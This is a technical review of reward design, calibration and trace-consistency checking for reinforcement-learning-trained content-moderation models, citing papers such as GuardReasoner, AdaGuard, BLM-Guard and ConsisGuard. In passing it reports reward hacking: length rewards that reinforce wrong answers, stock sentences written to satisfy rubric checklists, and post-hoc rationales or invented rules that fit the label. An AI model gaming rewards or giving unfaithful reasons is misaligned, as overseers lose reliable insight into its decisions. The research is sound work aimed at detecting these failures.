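The categories have to be clear enough for the labels to be reliable. Suppose a stricter forum banned the rent post. XGuard's list includes "Threats and Intimidation" and "Property Infringement", which covers damage to private property. If the post were labeled as the first and the model chose the second, the model would lose half its reward, though human reviewers could disagree about which category fits. A trace can also name the right category but give an invented reason for it. Alibaba did not train a version without the category credit, so the credit's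 effect on accuracy and reasoning is unknown.

### Paying for longer or shorter traces

Two related projects from the National University of Singapore reward length in opposite ways. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, wanted a model to think longer about cases it was getting wrong. Their model labels both a prompt and a reply, and its correctness score c gives half a point for each correct label, or zero if the format is wrong. The final reward is:

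reward = (c − 1) / min(length, β)²

Trace length runs from 0 to 1. When both labels are right, the reward is zero at any length. Otherwise it is negative, and a longer trace makes the penalty smaller until its length reaches a cap, β. The main model uses β = 1, and Eco, a version that needs less compute, uses β = 1/6.

| Output | Length 0.1 | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 | Length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
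| Both labels right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One label right, β = 1 | −50 | −8 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Both labels wrong, β = 1 | −100 | −16 | −4 | −1 |
| One label right, β = 1/6 | −50 | −18 | −18 | −18 |
| Both labels wrong, β = 1/6 | −100 | −36 | −36 | −36 |

With β = 1, a full-length output with both labels wrong receives −1, which is better than the −2 for a half-length output with one label right. GRPO can then reinforce mistakes. Suppose a group contains two fully correct rollouts and two rollouts with one mistake each, and the mistaken rollouts have lengths of 0.5 and 0.25. The rewards are 0, 0, −2 and −8, which average −2.5. Because −2 is above that average, training makes the longer mistaken rollout more likely. The lower cap in Eco removes this effect for traces longer than one-sixth of the scale.

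Despite this, the developers report that the length term improved F1 in their ablation. The main seven-billion-parameter model tended to write longer traces as training went on, while Eco's grew slightly and then levelled off. After training, Eco's outputs were 12% shorter at three billion parameters and 14% shorter at seven billion, and its F1 was only 0.4 and 1.1 points lower, so the extra length added little. The formula also does nothing to keep correct answers brief. The model writes the trace before the verdict is scored, so a reward for longer mistakes will probably lengthen the correct traces as well.

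*GuardReasoner-Omni*, from an overlapping team, penalizes length only when both labels are right:

reward = format × (accuracy − penalty)

penalty = 0.4 × tanh((tokens − 250) / 250), for correct outputs longer than 250 tokens

The length penalty levels off at 0.4 because the tanh function approaches 1. A fully correct output earns a reward of 1 at 250 tokens, about 0.70 at 500, and about 0.60 at 1,000. A fully correct output therefore always earns more than the 0.5 given for getting one of the two labels right. Raising the 0.4 above 0.5 would remove that guarantee. Wrong answers have no length penalty, so the model can try longer arguments on cases it hasn't solved.

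| Model and training | Prompt F1 | Response F1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, supervised only | 85.34 | 71.46 | 278 |
| 3 billion, GRPO without the penalty | 86.19 | 71.43 | 281 |
| 3 billion, GRPO with the penalty | 86.20 | 72.77 | 177 |
| 7 billion, supervised only | 85.35 | 71.81 | 280 |
| 7 billion, GRPO without the penalty | 86.05 | 73.05 | 280 |
| 7 billion, GRPO with the penalty | 86.39 | 72.85 | 177 |

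The penalty cut the output by more than a third with no clear loss of accuracy, so many of the removed words probably did not improve the verdict. The average ended well below 250 tokens, the length above which the penalty applies, so penalizing the longest traces seems to have shortened others too. The developers did not measure whether the shorter traces still gave the right reasons.

Designers have the most reason to keep reasoning traces from getting shorter when the policy has exceptions to work through, when people will read the traces, or when training has begun to reduce them to a bare label. NVIDIA's one-sentence traces, for example, lost most of the benefit of reasoning on policies that permit content a model has learned to flag. A length penalty makes more sense when a model handles many posts under familiar rules, especially after supervised training on wordy examples. Word count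 doesn't measure how much of a trace is argument and how much is padding. Before choosing a target length, a developer could group validation posts of similar difficulty by trace length and see where accuracy stops improving.

### A critic that knows the answer

*BLM-Guard*, the model for video advertisements, adds three scores to get its reward. The first score gives the label 0.5 for naming the right scenario, such as misleading marketing, and another 0.5 for also naming the right type of violation, such as exaggerated income. If the scenario is wrong, the label earns nothing. The second score is 1 point for correct formatting.

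The third score comes from a separate critic model. It receives the trace, the correct labels and the moderation guidelines, then writes principles for judging that case, such as whether the causes are clear or whether the trace attributes the risk correctly. It scores the trace 0, 0.5 or 1 on each principle, and the reward is a weighted sum. The developers let the critic set the principles for each case so that the reward could adapt to policy changes.

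| Training | Strict accuracy | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.783 | 0.867 | 0.776 |
| With reinforcement learning on rule-based rewards | 0.801 | 0.894 | 0.781 |
| With the critic's score added | 0.914 | 0.969 | 0.845 |

Strict accuracy requires both the scenario and the type to be right. The critic raised it by 11.3 points, far more than the rule-based rewards had. Strict accuracy is computed by comparing labels, so a judge's bias toward certain phrases could not have inflated it.

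The consistency score is weaker evidence. A "guide model" based on GPT-4o assigns it by rating how well the trace agrees with moderation principles, and the developers also call the critic used in training a guide model. If the two models are the same or similar, the moderation model was trained directly to raise the score later used to evaluate it.

It is also unclear whether better reasoning caused the gain in accuracy. The critic knows the correct labels and gives full marks only when both the reasoning and the conclusion agree with the policy, so its score is partly a second reward for the right label. The critic can also score a nearly correct answer above a much worse one, so the model can learn from hard examples even when every rollout is wrong. The developers do not report results for a version with a larger label reward or one with a critic that did not know the labels, either of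 which would help show how much the critique itself contributed.

### The case for and against rewarding the trace

The best argument for a rubric reward is that a moderation policy is written down, so a judge has something definite to check. For the rent post, the judge can check whether the model's trace quotes the threat correctly, mentions the exemption and covers any signs of a plan.

Research on judge models gives this some support. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) trains a model to find errors in answers, both sentence by sentence and overall. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness did worse than supervised fine-tuning on both measures. Adding a reward for the intermediate judgment of faithfulness, at half the weight of correctness, beat fine-tuning only at detecting wrong answers overall. Only a version with further rewards, including one for correctly predicting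 "incorrect" labels, consistently beat fine-tuning on both.

The main objection is that the model may learn to satisfy the checklist without doing the reasoning. If the checklist requires the trace to show that the model considered the exemption, the model can write "I have considered the exemption for exaggeration" every time. *LongTraceRL* (2026) describes a similar risk in questions about long documents, where the rubric score depends on how many of the relevant names and facts appear in the response. A model could raise its score by listing everything it had read.

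Judges also have biases and make mistakes. Capital One's researchers acknowledge in *AdaGuard* that their judge, GPT-OSS-120B, has stylistic and content biases. A judge that misreads an exemption will reward traces that misread it the same way. A judge that is given the correct label may score any fluent argument for that label too highly. The judge also has to score every rollout. At Meta, the judge's capacity limited how many rollouts the team could use, particularly when it had to check several criteria.

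AdaGuard also tests what a judge adds. Capital One trained four versions from the same supervised model, with or without the judge, and with or without a reward for reasoning only where it changes the verdict.

| Reward | F1 on new policies | Share of policies the model reasoned about |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | about 80 | nearly 100% |
| Judge only | about 80 | nearly 100% |
| Effect on the verdict only | 78.1 | 25% |
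| Both features | 80.0 | 37% |

When the model reasoned about everything, adding the judge made little difference to F1. With the reward for changing the verdict, adding the judge raised F1 by nearly two points, but the model also reasoned more often, which could account for the gain. This is much less encouraging than BLM-Guard's result. But the two critics do different jobs, and Capital One's model only chose between violation and compliance, while BLM-Guard had to name a scenario and a type.

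AdaGuard also rewards a reasoning trace for its effect on the verdict rather than how well it reads. Each time the model chooses to reason, the training program also samples a direct verdict, without reasoning, on the same content and policy. Reasoning that corrects a wrong direct verdict receives a reward of 1.5, and reasoning that replaces a correct one with a wrong one receives −1.25. If both verdicts are right, the trace receives 1.0 on a hard case and 0.8 on an easy one. If both are wrong, it receives −0.75. By the end of training, about 23% of the traces corrected the direct verdict and 17% made it wrong. The method needs extra samples, and a trace full of invented reasons can still receive 1.5 if it corrects the verdict.

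### Combining the trace and the verdict

If a developer does reward the trace, adding its score to the verdict's can let a good trace make up for a wrong verdict, as in the example for Meta's formula. The simplest protection is to reward the trace only when the verdict is right, which is how *LongTraceRL* prevents its model from raising its score by listing facts. *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies the scores for the trace, the answer and the decision to reason at all, so a zero on any of them cancels the credit for all three. On the rent post, a persuasive argument for "unsafe" would then earn no more than its format score.

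On hard examples, this protection can again leave GRPO with little or no training signal, because no trace gets a reward when every verdict in a group is wrong. BLM-Guard's added critique can still reward the best trace in such a group. Withholding credit from wrong verdicts probably does little harm if the model already gets some rollouts right on most inputs.

*AdaGuard* has a judge rate each trace from 1 to 5, and uses the rating to multiply a positive reward by between 0.5 and 1.5. When the verdict is wrong, bad reasoning increases the penalty, but good writing never reduces it. The multiplier is also capped at 1 when the direct verdict was already right. Without that cap, a polished but unnecessary trace on an easy case could earn 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, more than the 1.0 for a correct direct verdict, and the model would learn to reason when it didn't need to.

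The checklist can change during training too. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) counts an item only if satisfying it correlates with getting the right answer and some rollouts fail it. A stock sentence about the exemption would stop earning credit once every trace contained it. But when every rollout has the right verdict, the correlation can't be calculated, so this test can't distinguish a sound trace from a false one.

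Studies outside moderation disagree about whether a model can learn correctness and faithfulness at once. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) finds that the correctness reward stagnated when a faithfulness reward was added, as though the two cancelled out. By contrast, Yu and colleagues at Stanford matched the accuracy of outcome-only training after adding rewards for traces that affect the answer and that allow another model to recover it. They also improved both properties by fine-tuning on a small set of good traces before reinforcement learning, a step that requires no judge during training.

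A moderation team could sensibly start by rewarding only the correct label, the correct category if the category labels are reliable, and the correct format. It could then read a sample of traces at regular intervals and add a length or rubric term if the traces become too short or begin to include invented rules. If the team adds a rubric, the label should carry enough weight that a wrong verdict can never score higher than a right one. People, or at least a different judge model, should grade the trained model's traces, because the judge used in training will tend to give high scores to the kind of writing it rewarded.

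## Setting the threshold for blocking

A platform that blocks posts automatically needs a model whose scores still separate correct flags from mistaken ones at a strict cut-off. The scores usually do this less well when the model writes a reasoning trace first. When Chegini and colleagues at Apple allowed at most 1% false positives, a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model caught 40.0% of unsafe items when it gave its verdict directly and 13.8% when it wrote a trace first. Several remedies recover part of the loss, but there is little evidence that they work on moderation models trained with reinforcement learning.

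### Why a label is not enough

Removing an acceptable post usually does more harm than sending it to a human reviewer. A platform might therefore remove posts that the model rates above 98% likely to be unsafe, queue those between 60% and 98% for review, and leave the rest up. If the queue grows too long, the platform can raise the 60% limit. A model that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" can't be adjusted this way, because its false-positive rate is set by training.

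With a reasoning trace and the usual 50% cut-off, Apple's fine-tuned model wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe items, which is a high rate. Raising the cut-off lowers it, but keeps the correct flags only if they score higher than the mistaken ones.

The scores have to rank posts well, which is a different property from calibration. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the posts that score 70% violate the policy. Developers can often improve calibration after training with temperature scaling, which makes extreme scores milder by dividing the log-odds of every score by one number chosen on labelled data. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) fitted one such number for each of six general-purpose models and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But temperature scaling keeps the posts in the same order, so it doesn't change recall at 1% false positives.

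### How a trace pushes scores to the extremes

Once a trace has stated its conclusion, the label's probability reflects how well the label fits the trace rather than how borderline the post was. Liu and colleagues at Meta give this as the reason their own models' scores cluster near 0 and 1.

Chegini and colleagues found the same clustering. With a reasoning trace, most of their fine-tuned model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. Without a trace, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the wrong verdicts were less certain.

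The harmless input whose "unsafe" probability climbed from 9% to 99% shows this happening within one trace. It came from ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, and the model was a Llama with no moderation training. Chegini and colleagues also averaged the probabilities along the traces of all the safe items that a model wrongly flagged, and found a steady rise towards certainty in several models. The average is weaker evidence than it looks, because they selected items that ended in a wrong flag, so the curve had to finish above 50%. Still, it came close to 100%, well above what the selection required.

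Training on traces probably makes the problem worse. GPT-4o wrote the *GuardReasoner* traces to support known labels, so a trace nearly always makes its label obvious. Training on such examples pushes a model to put almost all its probability on the label its trace supports. Apple's results fit this explanation. At a 1% false-positive rate, the eight-billion-parameter Llama caught 29.5% of unsafe items with a trace and 31.8% without one before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it caught 13.8% with a trace and 40.0% without one, so most of the gap appeared during fine-tuning.

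### Recall at strict limits

The table gives the share of unsafe items that the fine-tuned Apple model caught at four limits on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive limit | Without trace | With trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

A reasoning trace reduces detection most when the limit on false positives is strictest. On the XSTest responses, the model with a trace caught 97.4% of the harmful ones at the 50% cut-off, but none when false positives were limited to 1%. Some harmless responses scored as high as any harmful one, so a cut-off high enough to avoid flagging them flagged nothing. Without a trace, the model caught 78.2% at the same 1% limit.

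All eight general-purpose models that Chegini and colleagues tested also caught more without reasoning, by 2 to 24 percentage points. QwQ-32B, the general reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, had one of the largest drops, from 31.7% caught without reasoning to 8.1% with it.

Na reports a similar gap between two different models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the LeanGuard encoder caught 44.8% of harmful items, while a larger reasoning model caught 10.1%. The two also differ in architecture, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone. Na doesn't report recall at a strict false-positive limit for the matched pair of Llama models.

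The 40.0% figure doesn't predict what a label-trained model would catch, because Apple's fine-tuned model was never trained to give direct verdicts. A model trained on labels alone might also become overconfident, though. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard, which gives its verdict directly, ranks posts well overall but makes many of its errors with more than 90% confidence.

Hu's results seem to favour reasoning, though the better calibration may come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a reasoning model's outputs had an average calibration error of 0.109, against 0.368 for the ordinary version. Its accuracy was also much higher, at 81.5% against 53.6%. If both models were overconfident across the whole range, their average confidence was similar, at about 92% for the reasoning version and 90% for the ordinary one.

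A reasoning trace can help under a strict false-positive limit when the model already makes few false positives. On CovidQA, a hallucination-detection test, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the bad answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it, at a 1% false-positive rate. With reasoning, its false-positive rate was only 2.4% at the 50% cut-off, so there were few confident mistakes to exclude to meet the 1% limit. An operator can check the false-positive rate at the 50% cut-off on its own data before deciding to turn reasoning off.

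### What it costs on a million posts

Suppose a platform checks one million posts and 1% of them violate its policy. That makes 10,000 violating posts and 990,000 acceptable ones. The table applies Apple's average rates to these posts.

| Setting | Violations caught | Acceptable posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With trace, 50% cut-off | 7,690 | 151,470 | 5% |
| With trace, 1% false positives | 1,380 | 9,900 | 12% |
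| Without trace, 1% false positives | 4,000 | 9,900 | 29% |

At the strict limit, the platform wrongly flags 9,900 posts whether or not the model reasons first, but the direct verdict catches 2,620 more violations. Seven in ten of its flags are still wrong, so a platform that removes posts without review may want a limit of 0.1%. It would then wrongly flag 990 posts and catch 1,980 violations with the direct verdict, or 370 if the model reasons first.

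These figures are probably optimistic for both modes. Chegini and colleagues report recall for each dataset at a cut-off that suits that dataset, but a platform has to choose one cut-off before it knows the correct labels.

### Does reinforcement learning make scores more extreme?

There is a simple reason to expect it. Suppose 70% of posts like the one in front of the model violate the policy, and the model answers "unsafe" with probability u. With an outcome reward of 1 for the correct label, the expected reward is:

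0.7u + 0.3(1 − u) = 0.3 + 0.4u

This is highest when u = 1, so training favours complete certainty even though 30% of such posts are acceptable. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and tests it on multiple-choice questions. After GRPO with an outcome reward, the models had at least 99% confidence in 61–69% of their wrong answers.

Work on mathematics supports this. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average confidence, wrong answers included, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Rescaling could correct that. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the ranking of answers by confidence got worse during GRPO as accuracy rose, which is more worrying for an operator with a strict limit.

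The most direct evidence for moderation comes from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), which studies models that judge text and images. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, trained partly with reinforcement learning, gave 99.8% of items a score of zero or one. At a 1% false positive rate, it kept only about 10% of its recall. Na ran the models in a number format with two or three significant digits, so rounding may have produced some of the identical scores. The model was also trained to imitate written reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, and either stage could have made its scores extreme.

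A graded score let Na's own label-only model abstain on the half of the items with its least confident predictions, which lowered its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5% on the remaining items. The model has a different base model from GuardReasoner-VL, so comparing the two again doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning trace.

### Averaging over several traces

The probability that an operator wants covers every trace the model could have written, not just one:

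P(unsafe | post) = Σ P(trace | post) × P(unsafe | post, trace)

The sum runs over every possible trace, which is too many to compute. But the model samples traces in proportion to their probability, so the unweighted average of a few sampled scores estimates the sum.

Suppose four traces on the rent post give "unsafe" probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.97, which average 0.74. An openly violent post might get 0.99 all four times, so its average is also 0.99. With a cut-off of 0.9 on the average, the platform blocks the violent post and leaves the rent post up. With a single trace, it would still block the violent post, but it would also block the rent post three times out of four.

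Liu and colleagues tried this on one of Meta's tasks. They measured how much recall at 90% precision improved over a single trace generated at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token.

| Traces averaged | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A single trace at temperature 1 gained 0.03 without any averaging, so averaging added at most 0.02. The dip at eight traces suggests that chance alone can change the result by 0.02. Temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 worked best because the model broke the output format more often above 1.0.

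Averaging scores across traces may help only a little, because it makes a difference only when traces disagree, and Na found that a new trace rarely changes the verdict. If every trace on an acceptable post leads to "unsafe", the average stays near 1 and the post remains above any practical cut-off. Averaging four scores that are each near 0 or 1 also gives only about five different values, which leaves little room to fine-tune the threshold. An operator would have to weigh the small gain against the extra computing time.

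Liu and colleagues present averaging as a fix for a problem they encountered during reinforcement learning, but they don't specify whether the model in this test had been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Reflecting before the final label

Meta's other remedy changes the output format so that, after the reasoning trace, the model gives a first decision, answers a few narrower questions (such as whether the content includes a web address), and then gives a final decision. On one task, this raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.77 to 0.89.

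This is by far the largest gain from any of the remedies, and it is a little puzzling. The last decision follows a trace and a first decision, so one would expect it to be even more certain than usual. Perhaps the narrower answers sometimes conflict with the first decision, and the final probability reflects that conflict. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The result covers one task, has no confidence intervals, and uses a measure that can exaggerate an improvement. Meta again doesn't identify the model's training stage. The template is easy to try, though, because it adds only a few fields to each output.

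### Combining scores with and without a trace

Chegini and colleagues suggest running the model in both modes and averaging the two scores. The invented scores given earlier for the rent post, 40% without a trace and 4% with one, average to 22%.

If the scores after a trace were all exactly 0 or 1, posts scored 1 would get a combined score of at least 0.5, and the rest would get at most 0.5. The direct score would then rank the posts within each group, which the score after the trace could no longer do.

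The combined score worked well for hallucination detection. With QwQ-32B on CovidQA, it caught 79.2% of bad answers at a 1% false-positive rate, more than either mode alone. The safety results are less impressive. The table gives recall at the same false-positive rate for models without moderation training.

| Model | With trace | Without trace | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.5% | 21.7% | 20.0% |
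| Llama-3-8B | 29.5% | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7% | 33.5% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.4% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24.1% | 36.1% | 33.0% |

The combined score roughly matches the direct verdict here, but it was more accurate at the 50% cut-off for four of the five models. An operator who only needs a strict cut-off gains almost nothing from the trace, but one who uses the same score for blocking and routine review may find the combined score worthwhile.

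None of these tests used a model that had learned moderation through reinforcement learning.

### Asking the model how sure it is

An operator can also set the strictness in the instruction. Chegini and colleagues told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least a given percentage sure, and still took the score from the label's probability. With reasoning on, a 90% requirement raised recall at a 1% false positive rate on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B, and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think, another general reasoning model. The instruction made less difference when models gave a verdict without reasoning, but those direct verdicts still performed better overall. A fine-tuned moderation model may respond less to such an instruction if its training prompts never included one.

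Another approach is to have the model write its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and use that number as the score. This worked badly. The table gives QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate across the safety datasets. The prompt asked for a stated confidence in every case.

| Source of the score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

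Reasoning improved the confidence scores that models stated, but on BeaverTails, HarmBench and SafeRLHF, blocking by those scores caught nothing, with or without reasoning. Models tend to repeat the same few numbers. If a model labels 3% of acceptable posts "unsafe" with a confidence of 95 and gives no post a higher score, an operator who must block less than 1% of acceptable posts has to let through everything scored 95, and so blocks nothing.

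Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than label probabilities for every model in *Safety-Flag*. This is compatible with the earlier result, because confidence stated in ten rough steps can match accuracy well on average and still be too coarse to pick out the top 1%. Stated confidence may be good enough to show a reviewer, but it is a poor basis for automatic blocking.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

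The remedies so far work around scores that training has already made extreme. A newer group of methods changes the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduces one called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence c after its reasoning. With z = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the reward as:

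reward = z − (c − z)²

A correct answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% and −0.25 at 50%. The model still does best by being right, but a confident mistake now loses more reward than a hesitant one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports much better calibration than ordinary reinforcement learning, with accuracy maintained. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, however, finds that existing calibration methods lower accuracy. A further problem for strict blocking is that c is a stated number and may be just as coarse as the ones above.

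Gao and colleagues avoid this by training the label's probability itself. Their method, PRDO, samples a trace, reads the probability p of the correct label, and scores it. With two labels, the score is:

score = 1 − 2(1 − p)²

If the correct label is "safe", the model scores 0.28 for giving it a probability of 40% and −0.96 for giving it 1%. An outcome reward would count both simply as mistakes. Training adjusts the model directly to raise this score. The trace receives no reward of its own, and a penalty keeps it close to what the original model would write.

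On the multiple-choice questions, PRDO reduced the share of wrong answers given with at least 99% confidence to about 1% or less. With the best possible cut-off for a 20% error rate, the models could answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of the questions than after GRPO. Gao and colleagues applied temperature scaling to every model, but it did not close this gap.

The task closest to moderation was judging whether a proposed answer to a maths problem was correct, which is also a choice between two labels. On the smaller of the two models tested, PRDO ranked errors better than GRPO but was 2.7 points less accurate. On the larger model, there was no clear difference in ranking or accuracy. A moderation team could reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy in return for a better ranking, but it would first have to confirm that PRDO improves the ranking.

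Other methods keep GRPO but change its reward or update. *SAVOR* (2026) adds a penalty for misplaced confidence when training models not to invent details of images. The method in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization* stopped the ranking from getting worse in two mathematics models. None of these studies trained a moderation model.

### Choosing the cut-off on held-out posts

The operator has to choose a cut-off whatever the source of the score, and taking the scores at face value is risky. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, compared three ways of choosing a cut-off for fast models that return a score without text. They limited the share of harmful items among those the system lets through, which differs from the false-positive rate.

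Reading the scores as true probabilities broke the limit in 42% of measurable cases. Choosing the cut-off that just met the limit on a separate labelled set broke it in 52%, though usually by a small amount. This happens because a cut-off that only just passes on one sample will often fail on the next. A statistical test called Learn Then Test broke the limit in 7.8%. It tries cut-offs in a fixed order and accepts each one only if a breach is unlikely given the labelled data. However, it found no acceptable cut-off in 129 of 282 settings.

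An operator can apply the same test to false positives. To show with 90% confidence that a cut-off flags at most 1% of acceptable posts, the operator needs at least 230 acceptable posts with no false flags. With 1,000 acceptable posts, up to five can be falsely flagged, which is half the 1% limit. Averaging, reflection and retraining all change the scores, so the operator has to repeat the test after any of them. The test also has to be repeated when the traffic changes, because the guarantee covers only posts like those in the labelled set.

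## Checking the trace against the policy and the verdict

Reading a reasoning trace can show whether the trace applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the trace. Moderation models fail each check often enough that a team should test for both failures. In one human study, the reasoning and the verdict disagreed on about 15% of prompts. At Meta, trace errors fell during reinforcement learning largely because the traces got shorter. Even a trace that passes both checks may not have produced the verdict.

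### Three bad traces for one post

Suppose a forum bans publishing a private person's home address without consent. A tenant writes, "My landlord is Dan Weller, 14 Elm Street. Go and tell him what you think of him." The correct label is "unsafe". A model could go wrong in three ways.

| Trace | Verdict | Applies the policy correctly | Verdict follows from the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The post gives a private person's home address and sends readers there. The privacy rule bans this." | safe | yes | no |
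| "The privacy rule exempts landlords, so the address is allowed." | safe | no | yes |
| "The policy bans complaints about landlords, and this is one." | unsafe | no | yes |

The first trace identifies the harm, but the verdict allows the post. Wang and colleagues call this under-enforcement in their work on ConsisGuard. Over-enforcement is the reverse, where the trace finds a post acceptable but the verdict is "unsafe". The other two traces rely on invented rules. An accuracy score would count the two wrong labels as errors but miss the problem in the third trace, which reaches the right label for a false reason.

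Moderation models may often give the right label for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write a critique of two chatbot replies and then pick the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct choices, and a specialised seven-billion-parameter model did so with 44%. This almost never happened on mathematics problems. Picking one of two replies is like moderation in that a guess is right half the time. The figures may be somewhat high because critiques that differed too much from a human's counted as flawed, even if they gave another valid reason.

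### How often the reasoning and the verdict disagree

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* gives the most careful human count of how often the reasoning agrees with the verdict. Its model, ARBITER, writes the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a deliberation that chooses between them. Two people independently read the output for 200 prompts, half of them safe. One judged that the deliberation agreed with the final label on 85.5% of the prompts, and the other on 85.0%.

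In some of the other 15%, ARBITER may have stopped before reaching a conclusion rather than contradicted itself, because it learned from deliberations limited to 40 tokens. The readers also found that about 15% of the outputs didn't meet the format's requirements, which include choosing a side.

ARBITER's reasoning reached the correct conclusion on about 80% of the prompts. At its published error rates, its labels would be right on about 86% of such a sample, so they may be more accurate than the reasoning that precedes them. But ARBITER was trained by supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained with reinforcement learning could behave differently.

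There is less evidence for reinforcement learning. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes a model that judges actions in graphical interfaces. Its developers noticed inconsistent outputs during GRPO and added a reward for agreement between the reasons and the judgment. In *BLM-Guard*, rule-based rewards barely changed the judged consistency of the traces. But the paper describes that score both as agreement with moderation principles and as consistency between reasoning and answer, so it is unclear which one it measures.

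### What Meta's judge found

Liu and colleagues at Meta tracked two kinds of error in traces as their models trained. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge both, and for one of them they also used the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, which detects statements that a source doesn't support.

Faithfulness and factuality errors both concern grounding, because Meta uses "faithfulness" to mean following instructions, not whether the trace produced the verdict. Skipping a review step would be a faithfulness error, and the invented exemption for landlords would be a factuality error.

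The errors depended on which model reinforcement learning started from. When Liu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, the model became much worse at following instructions. Its traces lost their structure, went off topic or broke the prompt's constraints. When they applied it after supervised fine-tuning, the traces stayed orderly but contained more claims that the policy didn't support. Reviewers may find these claims harder to notice, because an invented rule in an orderly trace looks much like a real one.

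These results complicate Meta's case for skipping supervised training. Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples may produce good labels, but a team that also needs usable reasons has to check how this training affects the traces.

The judge's error counts could also be misleading. They often fell during training, but Liu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to length collapse, since a shorter trace contains fewer claims that could be wrong. They conclude that the models' grounding did not improve and that the models were writing post-hoc rationales to fit the correct label. The measurements support the first conclusion better than the second, because a judge can identify claims that the policy doesn't support but can't determine from the text whether the model had already settled on its verdict.

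Meta shows these results as curves without printed values, so the size of the changes is hard to state. Liu and colleagues also don't report checking the judge's error counts against human readers. Their later comparison of rewards gives recall, precision and F1, which can't show whether the rubric reward reduced the errors in the traces.

### ConsisGuard

Wang and colleagues designed ConsisGuard to make traces do better on both checks. A judge model gives each trace one score for policy grounding and another for "decision entailment", meaning how well the verdict follows from the trace. The scores run up to 10, and a weighted average combines them:

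consistency = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

In the first of two training stages, DeepSeek-R1 receives the policy, the content and the correct label, and writes a trace to justify the label. The judge scores the trace, and the developers discard it if its consistency score is below a threshold. They then fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters on the remaining traces. The filter can remove a trace that cites an irrelevant rule, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote the remaining traces to justify a label it had been given.

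The second stage works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Wang and colleagues use a method called causal tracing to find the attention heads (components that carry information between parts of the text) that most affect the trace, and those that most affect the verdict. They combine the average activations of each set into a vector, r for the trace and y for the verdict. Traces with high consistency scores provide target vectors, r* and y*. Training then reduces this loss:

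loss = ‖r − r*‖² + ‖y − y*‖² + η‖(y − r) − (y* − r*)‖²

The first two terms pull each vector towards its target. Wang and colleagues added the third to preserve the relation between the trace and the verdict, but this term is zero once both vectors match their targets. The loss therefore makes the activations resemble those that accompany consistent traces. It doesn't test whether a different trace would lead to a different verdict.

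Neither stage uses reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the method would help a model trained with GRPO. The table shows what each stage added at seven billion parameters.

| Version | Prompts: F1 | Prompts: consistency | Responses: F1 | Responses: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.94 | 8.02 | 68.05 | 8.42 |
| Without the filtered traces | 75.90 | 9.13 | 77.85 | 9.30 |
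| Without activation alignment | 81.10 | 9.11 | 80.78 | 9.09 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 9.39 | 81.65 | 9.41 |

The filtered traces contribute more to accuracy than the alignment stage does. Removing the traces lowers F1 by 5.7 points on prompts and 3.8 on responses, while removing alignment lowers it by 0.5 and 0.9. Alignment does more for judged consistency, which it raises by about 0.3 in this model and about 0.6 in the smaller one. Wang and colleagues also report that filtering reduced both under-enforcement and over-enforcement, and that alignment reduced them further.

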